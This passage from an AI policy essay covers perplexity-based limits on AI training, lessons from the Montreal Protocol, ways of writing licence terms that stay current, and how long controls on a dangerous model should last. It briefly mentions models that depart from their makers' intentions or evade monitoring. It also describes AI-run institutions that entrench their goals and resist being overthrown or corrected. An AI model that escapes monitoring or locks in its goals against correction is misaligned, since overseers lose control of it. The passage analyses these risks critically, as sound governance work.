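In late 2026, the two leading American developers disagreed publicly about what a better measure would be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

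A model gives a probability to each possible next small piece of text. Its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A lower value means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct piece rose from 37% to 47%.

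A limit on perplexity avoids one problem with a limit on compute. A developer that finds a better algorithm can reach a given perplexity with fewer operations and so stay under a compute limit, but a perplexity limit would still cover the model. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes preferred a perplexity limit for this reason. Developers can also predict perplexity fairly well from smaller runs, so a regulator could apply the limit before a large run begins.

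OpenAI's proposal is still far from being a rule. It would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

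#### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reported the scores he used to show this. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

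Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by making the score worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

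*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming the perplexity score. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but a change in the training data or in what the model has to predict could be harder to judge, because the developer might have a good reason for it.

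Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit would miss. He compared 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, which is 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Ivanov says the result may not apply to the leading companies. If it does, a fixed limit would at best halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies subject to a limit would have more reason to improve everything it leaves out.

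Larsen and colleagues expect that under a working limit, companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they aren't allowed to use in full. If the limit held for five years while algorithms improved threefold a year, the first company to break it could get 243 times as much from the same chips, and so could anyone who stole the algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit despite this risk, because a delay is useful and people could improve the standard later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to how much of the work of building new models AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

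The companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss. For a pause of a few months, Larsen and colleagues have the stronger argument, since even an imperfect limit would gain some time. For a rule that has to last decades, Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning rules out using perplexity alone. A regulator could require a licence if a run crosses any one of several limits. GPT-4.5 would then need a licence because of its loss and o3 because of its capability score, and a company that wanted to avoid both limits would have to disguise both loss and capability.

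The test would also become outdated. Mowshowitz notes that models divide text into pieces differently, which makes scores hard to compare. Ivanov corrected for this, but a regulator would have to keep the correction up to date. If the test text leaked into training data, a model could score well by remembering it. Text from 2026 might also be a poor test of a model built in 2060. Each time the regulator replaced the text, it would have to retest some old models to convert the old limit to the new scale.

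### How governments kept the Montreal Protocol current

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided much of this drift. It originally required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

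Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But governments can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an adjustment, which binds every member about six months after the official notice, without ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, so governments regularly have to discuss whether the rules are still strict enough.

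An AI treaty could copy this division. States would ratify the list of things it regulates, such as training compute and capability, and a faster procedure would change the numerical limits. The division would be harder to use for AI, though, because a definition of training compute can become obsolete in two years, while CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, is always the same molecule. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, which made stricter limits easier to accept.

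#### The return of CFC-11

Even an up-to-date rule needs somebody to notice violations. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The most likely explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and that someone was making the gas again.

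Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China increased its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

The scientists who made the measurements didn't rely on what factories or governments declared. This is the strongest case for independent monitoring in the treaty's history, but the monitoring took about five years to expose the problem. Stations near enough to identify a source covered only part of the world, so the researchers couldn't trace all of the extra gas.

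### Why AI training is harder to observe

CFC-11 mixes through the atmosphere, so an instrument in Hawaii can detect a change that began in China. AI training leaves no such trace. Satellite images can show a large data centre, and electricity records can show how much power it uses, but it is hard to tell from either whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. There is also no worldwide measurement to compare with what companies declare.

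Chip sales may be the nearest substitute. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so a regulator could compare the number sold with the number that data centres report. This check becomes less useful as algorithms improve. On the threefold trend, a training run that needs 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 needs only 2 × 10²² after ten years. Sixteen of today's chips could do that in about a month, and no inspector would notice so few missing.

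A regulator can also test models that are on sale. If a small company's product can do something that supposedly requires a licensed training run, either the company broke the rule or the threshold is too high. Such tests would give useful warning of policy drift, but they can't detect a model that its maker keeps secret. Employees are more likely to reveal one, provided the law protects those who report violations.

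### Updating the example developer's duties

The example developer's licence needs two terms to limit practical drift:

> 23. The Company must report all the computation it uses to create, train or improve a model, including computation for failed runs, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Computation counts unless the rules exclude it.
> 24. Once a year the inspector must watch staff carry out each written procedure and report every difference between the procedure and what staff do. The Company must then change its practice or ask the Regulator to change the procedure.

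The threshold belongs in the licensing statute, because it has to bind companies that don't yet have a licence. The statute could require the Regulator to publish, every year, the smallest amount of compute known to produce a model as dangerous as Model M, and to set the threshold at a tenth of that amount. If the Regulator misses the deadline, the threshold would automatically fall to a third of its old value. Developers would then have a reason to want the review to happen, because a delay would make the rule stricter.

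The automatic cuts to the licensing threshold should stop at about 10²² FLOP, because licensing every smaller run would be impractical. If the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2027 and falls threefold a year, it will reach that level in 2035, when the example developer's duties will still have more than 40 years left. The Regulator would then have to rely mostly on supervising large companies, tracking chips and testing models on sale.

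## Deciding who may change a control and when it should end

Under the terms so far, the Regulator can refuse to weaken the example developer's containment duty for 50 years, but clause 3 ends the duty on 31 December 2076 even if Model M is still dangerous. If Model M stops mattering in 2040, the company must still guard it or destroy it. The drafter could avoid both problems by letting somebody change the duty later, but the company will then press that person to weaken it.

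### Rigid and flexible controls

The best argument for making a control hard to change is that its opponents can keep trying. A company that wants to sell a locked model can ask for permission every year, and it loses little if refused. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, there is a 78% chance that at least one will succeed within 50 years. A regulator that regrets granting permission can restore the rule, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

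However, the people who write a control usually know less about the danger than those who enforce it later. The forecasts for Bikini were wrong, and compute thresholds can go out of date within a few years. A rigid rule would keep such errors in force. The National Research Council warned that making a site's protection more stable may leave the institutions in charge less flexible, and it advised planners to keep future options open where sensible.

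One can also object on moral grounds that the living have no right to bind people who come after them. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use property without using it up. Jefferson calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because most of the people who could have agreed to it have died. By that reckoning, the example developer's duties would need fresh consent in 2046 and 2065.

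Jefferson expected people to reply that later generations can simply repeal a law they dislike. He thought the power to repeal was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can block a repeal that most people want.

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that later generations inherit improvements as well as burdens, and that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He thought it was enough that the burdens passed on did not exceed the benefits. He also argued that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing bad laws would make good laws hard to renew, and that anarchy could follow if property law lapsed.

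Madison has the better argument on containment. Later generations will inherit the dangerous model whether or not they inherit the duty to guard it, and the developer's trust fund pays for that duty in advance. Leaving the weights unguarded would restrict later generations more than the duty would, because they could not undo a leak. Jefferson's objection is stronger against a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would also deny later people any benefits because of what legislators believed in 2026.

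### What each procedure protects against

| Procedure | Error it mainly prevents | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date | Keeping an obsolete duty | A few opponents block renewal of a useful one |
| Periodic renewal of a permit | Forgetting that the duty exists | Officials renew it without looking |
| Supermajority | Weakening the duty after one close vote | A minority preserves a mistake |
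| Outside consent | Weakening the duty for profit | The outsider refuses out of caution |
| Reopener clause, which forces a review after a set event | Relying on old evidence | People disagree about whether the event has happened |
| Revision by a court | Serving a purpose that no longer exists | The court acts late or not at all |

Sunset clauses are risky for safety duties because protection ends if nobody acts. The US government's power to enforce security rules at roughly 3,200 high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and Congress had still not restored the power two years later. A fixed end date also lets a party wait until a commitment expires. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a scheme in which a country deposits valuable assets with a third party and loses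 them if it breaks a promise. If the country gets its assets back on a set date, it can behave well until then and break the promise afterwards.

Supermajority requirements have the opposite weakness. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to reconsider by 1990. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes. The Commission accepted a cautious method for calculating new limits in 1994, but the whaling countries have never had the votes to use it. The ban has therefore survived decades of pressure, which its supporters count as a success. But Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to do the same.

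Clause 13 relies on outside consent. A regulator that gains nothing from a sale has little reason to consent too early, but it may wait too long. The public would blame it if a disaster followed its consent, while few people would notice if a duty lasted ten years longer than necessary.

A reopener clause can correct this by requiring the regulator to reconsider the control. The National Research Council recommended such clauses for contaminated sites and suggested several triggers: unexpected changes in land use, warnings from monitoring or the public, better cleanup technology, and new rules on exposure. It also wanted regular reviews, with more frequent ones for controls that were performing badly, but warned against assuming that reviews would happen or work.

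Courts have long revised old charitable trusts under a doctrine called cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money for a campaign against slavery, and slavery ended while his relatives were still disputing the will. In 1867 Massachusetts' highest court redirected the money to help former slaves. But judges won't usually change a purpose just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to benefit Marin County, one of the richest counties in California, and the shares' value rose to several hundred million. In 1986 a court refused to let the trustee spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby.

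For the example developer, a court is mainly useful as a last resort. It could revise the terms of the trust if everyone named in the licence had disappeared, but it would probably act only after somebody noticed the problem and sued.

### Which error costs more

How hard a control should be to change depends on the cost of ending it too early and the cost of keeping it too long. Suppose a leak of Model M would cause $100 billion of damage. Another year of outside monitoring, at $20 million, is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of a leak by more than 0.02 percentage points. If containment also stops the company from earning $1 billion a year by selling the model, that threshold rises to about 1 percentage point. Both thresholds are low enough to justify making containment hard to weaken.

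Licensing is more expensive because it affects every developer and their customers. If it held back $10 billion of benefits a year, it would have to lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. For a disaster costing $16 trillion, the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, a reduction of 0.06 percentage points would be enough. People who disagree about how bad an AI disaster could be will therefore disagree about licensing, even if they agree about everything else. That is a good reason to let a legislature decide the future of licensing, while a regulator can decide about a single locked model.

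### Rolling stewardship

In 1995, a National Research Council committee proposed a less ambitious way to manage a long-lasting danger, which it called rolling stewardship. The National Environmental Policy Institute's *Rolling Stewardship* (1999) compares it to a relay race, in which a runner can't control the later legs but can run one leg well and pass on the baton. Each generation gives the next the information and tools to manage a site, and the next decides what to do with them. Planners only have to ask whether their arrangements will work for about 20 years.

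This is easier to achieve than institutional constancy, which requires people to stay faithful to the original promise. It also partly answers Jefferson, because each generation can reconsider the duty. But to do that sensibly, the next generation needs the reasons for the duty as well as the instructions.

The alternative is to build something that needs no one to look after it, such as a sealed underground repository. Edwards and Del Tredici (2013), in *Examples of Rolling Stewardship Beyond One or Two Generations*, opposed a plan to seal nuclear waste in one near Lake Huron. They argued that people forget abandoned waste and then fail to notice leaks. They wanted each generation to inspect and repackage the waste until someone finds a way to destroy it, with a ceremonial "changing of the guard" about every 20 years.

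The official review panel had asked them for examples of rolling stewardship, and they conceded that these were "not easy to come by". Several of their cases were failed disposal sites where later generations had to step in. Those cases show that stewardship may be necessary, but not that it works reliably.

Passing a duty from one generation to the next probably suits AI better than nuclear waste, because it requires fewer handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of success, a 50-year duty with two handovers has a 90% chance of surviving. A 1,000-year duty with about 50 handovers has an 8% chance.

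Sweden's advisers on nuclear waste tried to combine the two approaches. Their principle was that a repository should make inspection and controls unnecessary without making them impossible (quoted in Bråkenhielm, 2019, *Final salutations*).

Deleting Model M would come close to meeting the Swedish principle. Nobody would have to guard it any more, and a later generation that wanted such a model could train one, probably at much lower cost. Encrypting the weights and destroying the keys would be worse, because someone might eventually break the encryption after everyone had stopped watching the file.

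### AI systems as keepers

Both approaches assume that people are the only possible keepers. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make an institution far more stable than any in history. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI systems could avoid this in several steps:

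1. It stores its goals digitally, in many copies, and corrects any errors by comparing them.
2. It also stores AI systems that understand those goals. When a new situation arises, it can run an original system and ask what the goals require, much as if a court could question the authors of a constitution.
3. Other AI systems do the daily work. The institution checks them against the originals and resets any that have drifted.
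4. It becomes powerful enough to stop outsiders from overthrowing it.

"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years or longer. This depends on solving alignment well enough for the AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intended. The paper describes what might become possible, without claiming that it would be good.

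Patell and Guest consider a related idea in international politics, in which the United States might reassure its rivals by building AI systems that could not, or would not, help threaten other countries' survival. They call this a foreclosure guarantee because it removes an option in advance instead of making it less attractive.

The guarantee has to pass to successor systems. An AI system that keeps a promise might still help build a newer one that doesn't, so each system would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that developers can't yet make even one system refuse reliably. Small failure rates also add up. If the example developer replaced its AI keeper every year and each replacement had a 99% chance of preserving the guarantee, the guarantee would have about a 61% chance of surviving 50 replacements.

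The design proposed by Finnveden and his co-authors partly avoids this problem, because the original system remains available to check its successors. But a system from 2027 may not understand one from 2070 well enough to judge it. Keeping the original in charge of the daily work would be no better, since it would have to defend the weights against attackers with much newer AI.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking the guarantee. They would have to confirm that the known systems have it, and that nobody is secretly running a system without it. People with access to a model's weights can often remove its trained refusals cheaply.

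The technique would create a more serious problem if it worked. Researchers generally want to be able to change an AI system's goals so they can correct mistakes, and a lasting guarantee would be designed to make such changes harder. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could entrench badly chosen or malicious principles, a problem often called lock-in. A human institution that adopts a bad rule will probably change or collapse eventually, but an AI institution as stable as the one Finnveden and his co-authors describe might do neither.

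AI systems could still help with narrower tasks, such as calling every record-holder each year, comparing inspection reports or explaining an old file to a new official. They should have no power to move the weights or block an order from the Regulator, and people should be able to replace them at any time. If a system stopped working, a missing report would still trigger an inspection under clause 19.

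### Ending conditions in current proposals

Recent proposals to restrict AI differ most in what happens if governments can't agree. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date, and a state that withdraws must spend its 12-month notice period helping the others certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends an agreement that ends after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The end date may make the agreement easier to sign, but it also gives a government that wants the limits to end a reason to reject every proposed condition.

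*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. An official can easily tell whether these conditions have been met, but they could be met long before anyone knows how to make the models safe.

More than 71,000 people have signed a 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling on governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. These conditions are closer to what matters, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either had been met. A developer could cite scientists it employs to claim there is consensus, and its critics could cite other scientists to dispute that.

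### When the example developer's duties end

| Duty | It ends when | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | The Company has destroyed every copy, or anyone can download an equally dangerous model | The inspector's count and a search of unlisted places, or three yearly tests of the public model | The Regulator and the Default Regulator together |
| Monitoring | The containment duty has ended, and for five years the Company has neither done a large training run nor had the chips for one | Inspection reports, and records of chips, rented computing and electricity | The Regulator, but the attorney general can ask a court to overrule it |
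| Licensing | Developers can reliably find and control dangerous behaviour in new models | Ten years of incident reports and blind tests | The legislature, after a public report by an independent panel |

The second way to end containment applies when guarding Model M no longer reduces the danger, even if the danger remains. Inspectors would test the public model and compare its results with those in file 26-014, so nobody would have to run Model M. The company might also argue that power and water plants had become secure enough to resist an attack. The regulators shouldn't accept this as grounds for ending the duty, because testing it properly would require using Model M to attack copies of the plants' control systems.

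Ten years without an incident would prove little about licensing by themselves, so the panel should hide dangerous behaviour in some test models and see whether developers find it. Its members should have no income from AI companies. The legislature could still repeal the licensing law without waiting for the report, because in the United States one legislature generally can't stop the next from changing an ordinary law. The report would at least make it harder to repeal the law without public notice.

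The licence could include three more terms:

> 25. The Regulator may tighten the containment duty at any time. It may weaken or end the duty only if the Default Regulator agrees, and the change takes effect one year after both publish their reasons. If only one regulator exists, a court must approve the change instead.
> 26. In 2046 and 2066 the Regulator must review every term of this licence with people who had no part in writing it. Outgoing staff must explain to them in person what the duties are for. The reviewers must publish any changes they recommend.
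> 27. On 31 December 2076 whoever holds the weights must destroy every copy in front of an inspector, unless both regulators have extended the duty and secured the money to pay for it. This replaces the end date in clause 3.

The one-year delay in clause 25 prevents a regulator from releasing the weights in the weeks after a rival launches a similar model, when the pressure to do so will be greatest. Clause 26 applies rolling stewardship to the licence, at roughly the intervals Jefferson wanted.

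Clause 27 works like a sunset clause, except that if nobody acts, the model is destroyed instead of the protection lapsing. People who want to keep the model will have had 50 years to make their case. The Trustee should set aside money for the destruction early, because if the fund earns only 1% a year, the last monitoring payment will empty it on the day the destruction is due.
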